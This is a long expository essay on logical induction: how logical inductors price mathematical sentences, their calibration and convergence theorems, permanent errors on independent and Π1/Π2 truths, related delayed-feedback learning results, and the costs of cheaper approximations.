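A forecaster that always gets the last answer before it makes the next prediction can do better. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, studies an idealized version of Solomonoff's predictor with access to a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about the output of programs that may use the same device. Kusum proves that the predictor's bias converges to 0 on every sequence of zeros and ones, for any computable weights that depend on the predicted probabilities and add up to infinity. This includes sequences built from blocks like those of the clusters list. The predictor learns the first answer in a block before it predicts the second, and it eventually learns that the rest of the block will be the same,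 so only the first prediction in each block remains a guess.

### Ten percent on the far digits of π

Calibration theorems concern averages, so a reasoner can satisfy them while pricing some sentences too high and others too low. For lists that look random, Garrabrant and colleagues prove a stronger result about the price of each sentence.

They define randomness relative to the reasoner, since the digits of π are fixed and only look random to someone who can't compute them. A list of decidable sentences is pseudorandom with frequency p if, for every weighting of the kind used above, the weighted fraction of true sentences converges to p. In other words, no quick method that uses the market's prices can pick out a part of the list where more or fewer of the sentences are true. Lists of coin tosses have this property with probability 1. The theorem, Learning Pseudorandom Frequencies, is that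 on a pseudorandom list

P_n(φ_n) → p as n → ∞.

In the earlier list, φ_n is the statement "digit number Ack(n,n) of π is a 7". If no quick method predicts these digits, the probability that a logical inductor assigns to φ_n on day n tends to 10%. This limit does not follow from Preemptive Learning alone.

To see why the price must tend to 10 cents, suppose it fell to 6 cents or less infinitely often. A trader could start buying when the price drops below 8 cents and buy its full amount at 6 cents or less. Like the trader used to prove provability induction, it never holds more than one unsettled share in total. Every sentence is decidable, so its shares eventually settle and it can buy again, and the total it buys grows without limit.

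The amounts the trader buys are a weighting of the permitted kind, since it computes them quickly and continuously from the prices. By the definition of pseudorandomness, the fraction of its purchases that pay out converges to 10%, so it is eventually at least 9%. Since the trader has paid at most 8 cents per share, its profit is eventually at least 1 cent for every share bought, minus at most $1 for shares still open, and this profit grows without limit. If the price were too high infinitely often, a similar trader could profit by selling. Provability induction is the special case p = 1, where every sentence on the list is true.

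The theorem doesn't limit how long the price can take to reach 10 cents. It also doesn't apply to the clusters list, which isn't pseudorandom in the sense the theorem requires, because with equal weights the fraction of true sentences in the list never converges.

### Answers that arrive arbitrarily late

Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016) had already found a way to handle such lists in a slightly earlier paper, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*. They asked how a program could learn to predict large computations by watching the results of smaller ones. In their setting, a forecaster makes a series of predictions, and the answer to each may arrive after an arbitrarily long delay or never. They let chance generate the outcomes so that the right probabilities are well defined, which avoids the question of what the right probability for a fixed mathematical fact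 is.

Their main example resembles the clusters list, with real coins in place of digits. Forecasters predict the first coin once, the second 10 times, the third 100 times and so on, and learn nothing about a coin until they have made all their predictions about it. The penalty for each prediction is the square of its error. The best possible forecaster always answers 50% and gets a penalty of 1/4 each time. A "gambler" that is always certain of heads gets a penalty of 0 or 1, averaging 1/2.

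The usual way to judge a forecaster is by its regret, the amount by which its total penalty exceeds that of the best competitor in hindsight. Most learning algorithms are designed to make the average regret per prediction tend to 0. After four coins, the 50% forecaster has made 1,111 predictions, with a total penalty of 277.75. If the fourth coin landed heads, the gambler's total penalty is at most 111, all from its predictions about the first three coins. The 50% forecaster then has a regret of at least 166.75, or 15% of the number of predictions, even though it is the best possible forecaster. The same thing happens whenever a later coin lands heads, so its average regret doesn't tend to 0.

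No other forecaster can escape this if the competitors include one gambler that always bets on heads and another that always bets on tails. Some coins will land on a side to which the forecaster gave an average probability of 50% or less, and one of the gamblers will then be far ahead. Weighting the nth prediction in proportion to 1/n solves this by making each coin count about equally, but only because the blocks grow tenfold. If forecasters had to predict the kth coin 10^(10^k) times, the latest coin would dominate again.

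The paper's own algorithm, EvOp, compares two forecasters on a sparse set of predictions, each made after the answer to the previous one has arrived. In the coin example, this set includes at most one prediction per coin. The gambler's average loss per coin is then 1/2 and the 50% forecaster's is 1/4, so the gambler falls steadily behind. EvOp follows the forecaster that does best in its worst comparison with any other, after a penalty for being late in the list. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor prove that if some forecaster on the list gives the true probabilities on part of the sequence, and the answers there all arrive eventually, then EvOp's predictions on that part converge to that forecaster's. They prove no such guarantee for forecasters that are good but not perfect.

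Convergence can take extremely long. In the coin example, a gambler is expected to be only 25 points behind after 100 coins, and by then each forecaster has made about 10^99 predictions. The paper gives a general bound for a finite set of forecasters. Let g(n) be a day by which the answer to the nth prediction has arrived, and h(n) a day by which any two forecasters have disagreed again after day n. The bound is the day reached by starting from day 1 and applying g and h in turn, for a number of rounds proportional to log(1/p), where p is the accepted chance that EvOp has not yet converged. If answers arrive on day 2ⁿ, every round adds a level to a tower of twos, and reducing the chance of failure from one in a thousand to one in a million doubles the number of levels. In the paper's words, "To call these bounds 'weak' is an understatement". If some of the computations never finish, g is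 infinite and there is no bound.

*Logical Induction* uses the same idea to deal with the clusters list. Garrabrant and colleagues call a weighting patient if there is a function f, which may grow very fast, such that the total weight between day n and day f(n) never exceeds some constant. With a suitable f, a patient weighting can put only a limited total weight on any one block. If no quick method predicts the digits, the fraction of true sentences then converges to 50% under every such weighting. A more general version of the pseudorandomness theorem requires only this convergence, so a logical inductor's price for the nth clusters sentence on day n must tend to 50 cents, even though that price has a terrible record.

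### How much delay an average can stand

In later work on delayed answers, *Capacity-Constrained Online Learning with Delays* (Ryabchenko and Attias, 2025) shows that when every answer arrives d rounds late, the best achievable regret over T predictions with K options each grows in proportion to √(T(d + 1) log K). For a fixed delay, the average regret therefore tends to 0, halving each time T quadruples. If d is a fixed fraction of T, the regret is at least proportional to T, and the average never shrinks.

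When delays vary, the best known bounds depend on their total. Qiu, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Online Convex Optimization With Delayed Feedback*, give a single algorithm whose regret is roughly √(T + total delay) for a broad class of penalties. For more strongly curved penalties, such as squared error, the regret is roughly log T times the largest number of answers missing at once. Neither bound helps with the clusters list, where about 90% of the answers are missing at the end of every block.

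*An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) extends such bounds to calibration. Multicalibration requires a forecaster to be unbiased under many different tests at once, much as Recurring Unbiasedness does with its weightings. In the paper's example, a doctor estimates each patient's chance of having a disease and learns whether the patient has it at a follow-up visit, while other patients keep arriving. For one broad family of tests, the total error over T forecasts is at most proportional to √(T + total delay), so the average error tends to 0 if the total delay grows more slowly than T².

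If the nth answer is √n days late, the total delay grows like T^1.5 and the average error shrinks like 1/T^0.25, so making the error ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many predictions. If the nth answer arrives on day 2n, the total delay is about T²/2, and the bound no longer guarantees any improvement. On the clusters list, even if every answer arrived as soon as its block ended, the total delay at the end of a block would be about 0.4 × T². Proofs that arrive on day 2ⁿ involve much longer delays than any of these. EvOp's bound still applies to them, but it is a tower of twos, and the theorems about logical inductors give no rate.

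### What calibration implies for one chosen statement

*Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (2024) points out that perfectly calibrated forecasts can be perfectly accurate or highly inaccurate. If half the sentences on a list are true, a reasoner that prices all of them at 50 cents is perfectly calibrated but off by 50 cents on each. A reasoner that prices the true ones at $1 and the false ones at $0 is also perfectly calibrated, with no error.

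A good record over many sentences doesn't rule out a large error on any one of them. In a list of a million sentences, changing one price from $0 to $1 changes the average by one millionth of a dollar, so the record looks the same whether that price is right or wrong. Each sentence also belongs to many lists. "Program prg outputs 17 on input 32" belongs to the list of sentences about which inputs make prg output 17, and to the list about what prg outputs on input 32. The fraction of true sentences may be one half on the first list and close to zero on the second, and a reasoner can be calibrated on both whatever price it assigns to this sentence.

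Even when every price is the best one available, the calibration record does not show which sentences have large errors or how long those errors will last.

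## True statements that are never proved

A logical inductor's error on an independent sentence lasts forever, and its size depends on the limit of the sentence's price. The examples below assume that PA proves only true statements about the ordinary whole numbers.

### Why the price never settles at 0 or 1

Garrabrant and colleagues showed that P_∞(φ) < 1 for every sentence φ that Γ doesn't prove, and P_∞(φ) > 0 for every sentence φ that Γ doesn't refute, a theorem they call Non-Dogmatism.

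To see why, suppose Γ doesn't refute φ but the price of φ tends to 0. A trader with $1 buys one share when the price falls below 1/2, a second when it falls below 1/4, a third below 1/8, and so on. The purchases cost less than $1 in total, however many there are.

| Shares bought | Total paid, at most | Net worth if φ is true, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | +$0.50 |
| 2 | $0.75 | +$1.25 |
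| 10 | just under $1 | +$9 |
| 1,000 | just under $1 | +$999 |

Because Γ never refutes φ, every day has a plausible world where φ is true and each share is worth $1. The trader's net worth never falls below −$1 and has no upper bound, so the trader exploits the market. The price of φ therefore can't tend to $0. The same argument applied to "not φ" shows that the price of an unprovable sentence can't tend to $1.

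If φ is independent, this trader's bets are never settled. It profits only in worlds that the deductive process never rules out. A second trader can make the same bets on "not φ", so the argument shows that the price stays away from both 0 and 1, but not that it moves toward the truth.

The Occam bounds limit how close to the ends the price can settle. Let κ(φ) be the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs φ, in a programming language where no program is the beginning of another. For each logical inductor there is a constant C > 0 such that

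P_∞(φ) ≥ C × 2^(−κ(φ)) if Γ doesn't refute φ, and

P_∞(φ) ≤ 1 − C × 2^(−κ(φ)) if Γ doesn't prove φ.

A single trader can enforce this for all sentences at once. It sets aside 2^(−m) dollars for each program of m bits, at most $1 in total, and spends that money on the sentence the program outputs if that sentence's price gets low enough.

For LIA, we can estimate C from the limit on each trader's winnings. Suppose this trader is number 20 on the list, so it can win at most $6,291,456. It starts buying φ when the price falls to 2^(−κ(φ))/6,500,000, and would own 6.5 million shares by the time the price had halved. The shares would cost at most 2^(−κ(φ)) dollars in total. If Γ doesn't refute φ, owning them all would put the trader more than $6,291,456 ahead in some plausible world. That is impossible, so the trader never finishes buying, and the limit belief in φ is at least 2^(−κ(φ))/13,000,000.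 For a sentence whose shortest program has 100 bits, this is about 6 × 10^(−38), so the bound excludes almost no probabilities.

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a version for infinitely many sentences, called Uniform Non-Dogmatism. If a program can list φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, … and Γ is consistent with all of them together, then there is some ε > 0 such that P_∞(φ_n) ≥ ε for every n.

For example, suppose an inductor starts from pure logic, and let φ_n be the conjunction of the first n axioms of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. If the inductor treated the axioms as independent coin tosses, the probability of φ_n would be 2^(−n), which tends to 0. By the theorem, the inductor's probability for φ_n doesn't tend to 0 if ZFC is consistent. If it did, a trader could buy one share of a conjunction priced below 1/2, one of a conjunction priced below 1/4, and so on, and every share would be worth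 $1 in a world where all the axioms hold.

### Whether Peano arithmetic is consistent

A theory is consistent if its axioms don't imply a contradiction. PA can express its own consistency as a statement about whole numbers, because proofs are strings of symbols and we can number the strings. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if PA is consistent, it doesn't prove this statement. PA doesn't refute the statement either, because the statement is true and PA proves only true statements.

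For any computable function f, the price on day n of "no proof of a contradiction from PA has f(n) or fewer symbols" tends to $1. Each of these sentences can be proved in PA by checking the finitely many strings of at most f(n) symbols. The function can grow as fast as Ack(n,n), so the price tends to $1 even when the proofs are too long for any computer to check. If ZFC is consistent, an inductor over PA also assigns prices that tend to $1 to the corresponding sentences about ZFC.

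A program that called every theory consistent until it found a contradiction would do equally well on these sentences, but it would be wrong for a long time about an inconsistent theory whose contradictions are hard to find. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor does better when a computer can quickly write out a list of inconsistent theories. Its price for "the nth theory is inconsistent" on day n tends to $1 as n grows, however long the shortest contradictions are.

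The probability that a logical inductor assigns to "PA is consistent" converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose that value is 0.8. The inductor's probability that PA has no proof of a contradiction within a million symbols still converges to 1, and the same is true for 10^100 symbols or any other particular length.

These beliefs are coherent because of nonstandard numbers. The axioms of PA are true of the ordinary whole numbers, but also of larger structures that contain extra "numbers", each greater than all of 0, 1, 2 and so on. In some of these structures, one of the extra numbers satisfies PA's definition of a proof of a contradiction. This "proof" is infinitely long by our standards, but PA cannot prove that it doesn't exist. The inductor assigns the other 20% of its probability to structures like these.

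Anyone who is sure that PA is consistent can add this as an assumption. Garrabrant and colleagues define the conditional price of φ given ψ as the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ, capped at $1. They prove that the conditional prices form a logical inductor over the theory Γ with ψ added. The price of "PA is consistent" given itself therefore tends to $1. But the enlarged theory can't prove its own consistency, so the conditional price of that new consistency statement doesn't tend to $1, even if the statement is true.

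Uncertainty about consistency can also affect an inductor's estimates of its own future prices. Garrabrant (2016), in *Logical Inductors that trust their limits*, described an inductor over PA that sets all its prices to $0 forever if it finds a contradiction in PA. It never finds one, but PA can't prove that. PA can prove that the price of a trivial truth such as "φ or not φ" tends to $1 if PA is consistent and to $0 if it isn't. The price therefore tends to $1, but the inductor's estimate of the price's limit tends to the probability it assigns in the limit to PA being consistent, which is 0.8 in the example.

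Garrabrant asked whether some inductor avoids this mismatch. A commenter tried to construct one, but the proof contained an error. The same commenter sketched an argument that the doubt is harmless over any computable period, because assuming that PA is consistent doesn't change the inductor's expectation of its price for a sentence on day f(n), for any suitable computable f.

### Choosing a limit in advance

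The 80 cents in the example was arbitrary. The actual limit depends on the inductor, and Sam Eisenstat proved that it can be almost anything for finitely many independent sentences.

Eisenstat proved that the limits of universal inductors are dense under weak convergence. Universal inductors are a variant of logical inductors that start without axioms and assign probabilities to worlds, which are infinite sequences of zeros and ones. Density here means that for any probability distribution over worlds, any finite set of yes-or-no questions that each depend on finitely many digits, and any margin of error, some universal inductor's limiting probabilities are within that margin of the distribution's on every question. The result carries over to logical inductors by conditioning.

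The proof adds one trader to LIA with a much larger budget than the others. To make the price of "PA is consistent" settle at 1 cent, this trader sells shares whenever the price is above 1 cent and buys them whenever it is below, in proportion to the gap. At 31 cents, for example, it sells 0.3 of a share for 9.3 cents. If the probability of consistency were 1%, it would pay out 0.3 cents on average for those shares, and none of its trades would have an expected loss.

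MarketMaker limits the mixture's total winnings to $1, and the other traders can subtract at most $2, so the new trader can win at most $3. We can now work out how much it can lose. Let x be its net worth if PA is consistent and y its net worth if PA is inconsistent. None of its trades loses money on average at 1% odds, so

0.01x + 0.99y ≥ 0.

Since y is at most $3, x is at least −$297. This limits the new trader's losses, so every other trader's winnings are still limited and the market is still a logical inductor.

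The price has to settle at exactly 1 cent. If it settled higher, the new trader would sell shares every day, and its net worth in worlds where PA is inconsistent would pass $3. If it settled lower, the trader would buy every day and pass $3 in worlds where PA is consistent. Eisenstat knew of no earlier construction of a logical inductor with a known limit for a particular independent sentence.

This inductor has an error of 0.99 on the consistency of PA forever. With a target of 99 cents, the permanent error would be 0.01. The method also works for several sentences at once. Three independent sentences have up to eight combinations of truth values that Γ doesn't rule out. If we assign these combinations any positive fractions that add up to 1, some logical inductor has exactly those fractions as its limit beliefs.

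For a finite list of independent sentences, the logical induction criterion requires little more than coherence. A logical inductor's permanent error on a given independent sentence can be arbitrarily close to 1. But someone who knows which sentences on a finite list are true can build an inductor that is almost right about every one of them.

### Some truths must have limits near zero

For every ε > 0, each logical inductor over PA has a limit belief below ε in some true sentence of arithmetic. This follows from limit coherence and Alfred Tarski's theorem that no formula in the language of arithmetic is satisfied by exactly the code numbers of the true sentences.

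The true sentences of arithmetic can be put in a list, though no program can produce it. As n grows, the inductor's limit belief in the conjunction of the first n sentences never rises, so it converges to some number w. This w is the probability that the limit beliefs give to the world in which exactly the true sentences hold.

Suppose w were 0.3. Far enough along the list, we could find a conjunction A of truths whose limit belief was below 0.6, say 0.5. Now take any sentence φ:

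- If φ is true, some longer conjunction on the list includes both A and φ, so P_∞(A and φ) is at least 0.3.
- If φ is false, then "not φ" is true, so P_∞(A and not φ) is at least 0.3. That leaves at most 0.2 for P_∞(A and φ).

Half of P_∞(A) is 0.25, which separates the two cases. So φ would be true exactly when there is a day N such that, on every later day n,

P_n(A and φ) > ½ × P_n(A).

A computer can calculate the prices, so we can write this condition as a formula of arithmetic. The formula would define truth, which is impossible by Tarski's theorem. The same argument works for any positive w, so w must be 0. So for every ε, some conjunction of finitely many truths has a limit belief below ε. This conjunction is a true sentence, and the inductor's error on it eventually stays above 1 − ε.

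Eisenstat published a more general version of this argument. It shows that an inductor's limit beliefs give zero weight to any single world that isn't the limit of a computable sequence of guesses. The world of arithmetical truth is one such world.

Uniform Non-Dogmatism does not conflict with this. It guarantees a positive probability that infinitely many sentences are all true, but only when a program can list those sentences, as with the axioms of ZFC. No program can list all the truths of arithmetic, so the guarantee does not cover them.

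The derivation does not depend on traders, so it applies to any coherent distribution that is a limit of computable guesses. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) constructs some of these distributions. One is built by going through all sentences in order, accepting each one that is consistent with PA and the sentences already accepted, and giving accepted sentences probability 1 and the rest 0. By Tarski's theorem, this procedure must reject some true sentence.

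Mixing several such distributions gives probabilities between 0 and 1, but some true statements still get probability 0. In a mixture of ten, each component assigns probability 0 to at least one true statement. The conjunction of ten such statements, one for each component, is true and has probability 0 in the mixture. Because of Non-Dogmatism, a logical inductor never assigns a true statement probability 0 in the limit.

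The Occam bounds imply that true sentences with very low limiting beliefs must be complicated. With the constant estimated above for LIA, any program that outputs a true sentence with a limiting belief below 10^(−30) is at least 77 bits long.

### The cost of believing every universal truth

The statement that PA is consistent is a Π1 sentence, which means it has the form "for every x, R(x)", where R is a property that a computer can check for any given number in a limited time. Goldbach's conjecture and the claim that a particular machine never halts are also Π1 sentences. A single counterexample refutes a Π1 sentence.

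A Π2 sentence has the form "for every x there is a y such that R(x, y)". The twin prime conjecture is one, because it states that for every number there is a larger pair of primes that differ by 2. The claim that a program halts on every input is another. A finite check generally can't refute a Π2 sentence, because showing that some x is a counterexample means ruling out infinitely many values of y.

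A logical inductor never becomes certain of a true Π1 sentence that Γ doesn't prove, even though it seems reasonable to become certain as more and more instances are confirmed. Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that a computable reasoner that does become certain of all true Π1 sentences, and meets certain coherence conditions, must give low probability to some true Π2 sentences. They proved this in July 2013 at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, which released the result in *New report* (2014).

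*Inductive Coherence* (2016) calls a distribution P approximable if some program produces, for each sentence φ, a sequence of guesses that converges to P(φ). Sawin and Demski proved that if a coherent, approximable distribution gives probability 1 to every true Π1 sentence, it gives arbitrarily low probabilities to some short true Π2 sentences.

A self-referential sentence is enough to prove this. Let P_n(φ) be the program's nth guess for φ, and let G be the sentence

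"for every N there is an n > N such that P_n(G) < 0.01".

So G is true exactly when the guesses for G fall below 1% infinitely often. G is a Π2 sentence because a computer can calculate each guess.

Suppose G were false. Then after some n, say 5,000, the guesses for G would never fall below 1%. The sentence "P_n(G) ≥ 0.01 for every n > 5,000" would be a true Π1 sentence, so by assumption it would have probability 1. It implies that G is false, so by coherence G would have probability 0. But then the guesses would fall below 1% and stay there, making G true, which is a contradiction. So G is true. Its guesses are therefore below 1% infinitely often, and since they converge, P(G) is at most 1%.

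We can replace 1% with 10^(−100), or with any other fraction that has a short description, and G remains short. A true sentence can even have probability 0. Let G_k be the version of G with 1/k in place of 0.01. All of these sentences are true, and we can combine them into one Π2 sentence, "every G_k is true". This sentence is also true, and its probability is at most 1/k for every k, so its probability is 0.

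In 2013, Marcus Hutter and others proposed a way to assign probabilities to sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues cite Sawin and Demski's report as showing that this method has no computable approximation.

The theorem doesn't apply to logical inductors because they never become certain of a true Π1 sentence that Γ can't prove, such as the consistency of PA. In return, they never give any true sentence a limit belief of 0.

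They can't avoid large permanent errors on such sentences altogether, though. Take the version of G with 1/2 in place of 0.01, and let P_n be an inductor's own prices:

- If G is true, its price is below 50 cents infinitely often, so its limit belief is at most 0.5.
- If G is false, its price is at least 50 cents from some day on, so "not G" has a limit belief of at most 0.5. The true Π1 sentence that the price never again falls below 50 cents after that day implies "not G", so its limit belief is at most 0.5 as well.

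Every logical inductor over PA therefore has a permanent error of at least 0.5 on some true Π1 or Π2 sentence. By contrast, we can make the error on the consistency of PA as small as we like by choosing a suitable inductor.

### Whether these are errors at all

If the price of "PA is consistent" converges to 80 cents, the error is 0.2, assuming the right price is $1. Some people would dispute that assumption, because no proof from PA will ever settle the bet.

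Garrabrant and colleagues count Non-Dogmatism as a virtue because they want a reasoner to avoid extreme beliefs about mathematics that have no basis in proof. The deductive process never provides evidence against nonstandard numbers, so they think the inductor should not rule them out. They jokingly compare an inductor's uncertainty about the consistency of PA to a human philosopher's. Non-Dogmatism also lets us condition an inductor on any statement consistent with its theory.

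In a structure with extra numbers, no formula of arithmetic is true of exactly the ordinary whole numbers. A participant in an online discussion of logical induction pointed this out after somebody suggested that a trader could specialize in the ordinary numbers, since those are the ones we are asking about, and ignore the rest. If a formula were true of exactly the ordinary numbers, it would be true of 0, and whenever it was true of a number it would be true of the next one. By PA's axiom of induction, it would then be true of every number in the structure, including the extra ones.

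The trader therefore can't express its specialty in the language of the sentences it trades. It could buy "PA is consistent" because its programmer believes it, but it would never collect its dollar, and a trader that bet against the sentence would never have to pay.

The same discussion covered a rule that raises the probability of a universal claim toward 1 for as long as nobody has found a counterexample. Under this rule, the probability of every true Π1 sentence converges to 1. The rule also assigns probabilities near 1 to the many false Π1 sentences whose first counterexample is extremely large. If its limiting probabilities are coherent, Sawin and Demski's theorem applies to it as well.

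The argument that these really are errors is strongest for Π1 sentences. PA is consistent exactly when a machine that searches for a contradiction in PA never halts. The machine's program determines everything it does, and it doesn't find a contradiction after any finite number of steps. Anyone who holds that "this machine never halts" has no correct price would have to say the same of every such machine whose behavior PA can't settle, such as the 372-state machine mentioned earlier. That seems a strong objection to the view that only proofs can make a belief right or wrong.

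But this doesn't mean the inductor has reasoned badly. It is given only the theorems of PA, and those are also true in the structures where the search "succeeds" at a nonstandard step. People are more confident that PA is consistent because they take its axioms to be true of the numbers they count with, a reason that isn't among the inductor's theorems. The inductor's probability can therefore be wrong without any trader having missed an opportunity to exploit it, as with the unknown digits of π. For a digit, a long enough calculation eventually removes the error.

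### Paying out without a proof

If the trouble is that proofs never settle these bets, we could try settling them another way. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2024) proposes a market that does this.

Critics object that logical induction depends on a particular theory and can't explain why we should trust that theory. Ideally, they write, we would trust formal theories because those theories make a lot of money on the market. They also object that logical induction tells us nothing about how the probability of "P(x)" relates to that of "some x has property P". This second objection is too strong, because PA proves that if 5 has the property then some number does, and the limit beliefs are consistent with this. But the limit beliefs can lack a connection in the other direction. "Some number is a proof of a contradiction from PA" can have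 a probability of 20% even though each particular number has a probability of 0 of being such a proof.

Bets can be settled wrongly if the value of a share on day t depends on checking its sentence on only the numbers up to t. For example, the sentence "there is an x that is at least as large as every y" is false, because there is no largest number. But it is true of the numbers up to t, since t is the largest of them, so the share would be worth $1 every day. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that no computable rule of this type can make the value of every share converge to its sentence's truth value.

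They settle bets with a game instead, adapted from the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka. The owner of a share in "some x has property P" may choose any finite set of numbers and exchange the share for one in "one of these numbers has property P". If the sentence is "every x has property P", the opponent chooses the finite set, and the owner gets a share in "all of these numbers have property P". Each move removes a quantifier ("some x" or "every x") until only a finite calculation is left, and the share pays $1 or nothing depending on the result.

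In the bet on "PA is consistent", the opponent must name a finite set of strings, and the owner wins if none of them is a proof of a contradiction in PA. Since PA is consistent, the owner wins whichever strings the opponent names, and the bet pays out without a proof that PA is consistent.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh call a sentence constructively true if some computer program can always win the game as the sentence's owner. They state a theorem that the price of every constructively true sentence tends to $1, and that the price tends to $0 if a program can always win as the opponent. They note that the theorem does not settle what happens to the price when no program can always win for either side, and that the limiting prices won't form a probability distribution in the usual sense.

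The theorem can't hold as stated for a market that a computer can run. In the game for a true Π2 sentence, the opponent names some values of x, and the owner searches for a matching y for each. The search always succeeds, so the owner has a winning program. If the sentence is false, the opponent wins by naming an x that has no matching y. The theorem would therefore imply that the price of every Π2 sentence tends to its truth value. Now let G be true exactly when its own price in this market falls below 50 cents infinitely often. If G were true, its price would tend to $1, which would make it false. If G were false, its price would tend to $0, which would make it true.

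The gap in the proof seems to be that the rules let a player pass indefinitely. An opponent who is going to lose the game about the consistency of PA can keep the owner's money tied up by never naming any strings, much as the money stays tied up in a logical inductor. A deadline for each move would make the opponent pay, but the owner of a true Π2 sentence would then lose whenever the search for y took longer than the deadline.

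## Cheaper versions of logical induction

LIA is far too slow for practical use. A faster program based on the same idea has to search for prices less carefully, check fewer truth assignments or run fewer traders. Each of these shortcuts can prevent the program from ever correcting some errors that LIA would eventually correct.

### Where the cost comes from

MarketMaker, the part of LIA that sets prices, searches for them by brute force. Garrabrant and colleagues let the traders' combined order gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, so the search becomes finer every day. If it tries all prices from $0 to $1 in steps of 2^(−n) dollars, it may have to try roughly this many lists of prices:

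| Sentences in the day's orders | Price lists on day 10 | Price lists on day 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| 5 | 10^15 | 10^30 |
| 10 | 10^30 | 10^60 |

For each list, LIA tries every way of assigning true and false to the sentences to find the best case for the combined order. Ten sentences have 1,024 assignments, and 40 have more than a trillion.

This check can be much faster without changing the result. MarketMaker limits the gain in every assignment, even contradictory ones, so we can find the best case for each sentence separately and add up the gains. If the order buys three shares of φ at 40 cents and sells two of ψ at 30 cents, the best case is that φ is true and ψ is false, which gives a gain of 3 × $0.60 + 2 × $0.30 = $2.40.

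The same trick doesn't work for Budgeter, which limits each trader's losses only in plausible worlds. Once the deductive process has proved "φ or ψ", a trader that has bought both φ and ψ can lose its stake on either one but not on both. Budgeter therefore has to check assignments of truth values to all the sentences the trader has ever traded.

It also has to do this for every copy of each of the n traders active on day n. A trader's copies all place the same orders if their budgets are larger than the most the trader could have lost so far, so LIA can treat those copies as one. If no trader could have lost more than $1,000 by day 100, about 100,000 copies still remain.

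### Errors that shortcuts make permanent

The simplest way to save time is to use a short, fixed list of traders. Suppose there are only two, one that buys every sentence the deductive process has proved and one that sells every sentence it has refuted. The prices of theorems still end up at $1, and those of refutable sentences at $0.

In the earlier list for the program prg, the nth sentence is "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2" and its proof arrives on day 2ⁿ. Neither trader mentions the sentence before then, so its price stays at 0. The error of 1 on the 30th sentence lasts more than a billion days, and the error on the 31st lasts twice as long. However many of these sentences the deductive process proves, the market still prices the next one at 0. Provability induction therefore fails, and the market does no better on this list than the trivial procedure that prices everything at $0 until it finds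 a proof.

A third trader could correct this by buying the nth sentence whenever it costs less than 99 cents on day n. But that trader would not correct the prices of a list of sentences about some other program. With a fixed set of traders, the market learns only the patterns that those traders can express.

Considering only prices in whole cents also saves time. Ten sentences then have about 10^20 possible price lists on any day, compared with 10^60 on day 20 of the full search. Suppose one in three sentences in a sequence is true and no quick method can tell which. A logical inductor's price for the nth sentence on day n tends to 33⅓ cents, but the rounded price has to be 33 or 34. A trader that buys at 33 and sells at 34 gains at least a third of a cent per share on average. After trading one share of each of a million sentences, it is more than $3,000 ahead, and its winnings keep growing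 without limit.

Rounding can also cause much larger errors. Suppose PA proves that exactly one of 1,000 sentences is true but doesn't settle which. Coherent prices add up to $1, so at most 100 of the sentences can cost a cent or more, and at least 900 cost nothing. If the true sentence is one of those priced at zero, its price is off by $1 forever. Non-Dogmatism rules this out for a logical inductor.

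MarketMaker could also stop its search early, for example by allowing the combined order to gain up to a millionth of a dollar every day. The total allowed gain then has no limit, so the proof that no trader exploits the market fails. The copies of trader 20 have a combined weight of 2^(−20), slightly less than a millionth. If this trader orders at most one share a day of a theorem that no other trader mentions, the theorem can cost $0 forever, even after it is proved. A trader that increases its orders as it profits would eventually force the price up, so a market with a fixed tolerance needs such traders.

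The last way to reduce computation is to check consistency only partially. Suppose we count a world as plausible whenever the proved sentences are true in it, and ignore the meaning of "and", "or" and "not". Then even after "φ or ψ" is proved, φ and ψ are both false in some plausible worlds. In the earlier example where φ costs 20 cents and ψ costs 30, a trader that keeps buying both now risks an unlimited loss in those worlds, so it no longer counts as exploiting the market. These prices can therefore last forever, and coherence in the limit is no longer guaranteed.

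Budgeter could instead check a fixed random sample of 1,000 worlds. A conjunction of 30 sentences whose truth values have no known connection is true in only one of about a billion assignments, so the sample almost certainly contains no world in which it is true. A trader that sells the conjunction then appears to risk nothing, and Budgeter never stops it. The trader can keep the price close to $0 forever by selling enough shares. If all 30 sentences are true, the error is close to 1, and the trader's losses in the true world can cancel any amount that other traders win there.

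### Giving traders less time

An inductor could also reduce computation by using every trader that meets a stricter time limit, instead of a fixed list of traders. Garrabrant and colleagues write that stricter definitions of efficiency would give "dumber" inductors that run faster. They add that an inductor built from linear-time traders would combine them in the same way but lack some of the usual properties.

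For provable patterns, the main drawback is delay. Suppose writing down the nth sentence on a list takes n² steps. A linear-time trader can't write it on day n, but it can on about day n², when it has that many steps available. Apart from the trader's own bookkeeping, the inductor can therefore learn to price the nth theorem correctly by day n². For the 1,000th theorem, that is day 1,000,000, which is still long before the proof if the proof arrives on day 2^1,000. If writing the nth sentence takes n^10 steps, the correct price for the 1,000th theorem is delayed until day 10^30.

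Giving the traders more time can remove an error on self-referential sentences, as in the earlier example of two inductors whose average is not an inductor. Let χ_n be a sentence that is true exactly when the first inductor prices χ_n below 50 cents on day n. The first inductor's error on χ_n that day is always at least 0.5. The second inductor's error tends to 0 because its traders have time to compute the first inductor's prices.

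This means that the less computation an inductor needs, the easier it is for others to answer the questions it is certain to misprice. Suppose an inductor needed only n³ steps to compute its prices for day n. On day 1,000, that is a billion steps, which would take an ordinary computer about a second. The inductor would still have an error of at least 0.5 on χ_1000 that day, although anyone with a computer could find the answer in about the same time.

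### A two-day run

Monastic Academy's *Logical induction in Python* is a public implementation of LIA, written to be simple rather than fast. At each update, the user supplies one proved sentence and one trader, so the code doesn't list all possible traders. The code then looks for prices at which the traders supplied so far gain almost nothing.

The published example has two updates and three sentences. It prints these prices for two of them:

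| Sentence | After update 1 | After update 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The sky is blue | $1 | $0 |
| The sky is blue or the sky is green | $0 | $1 |

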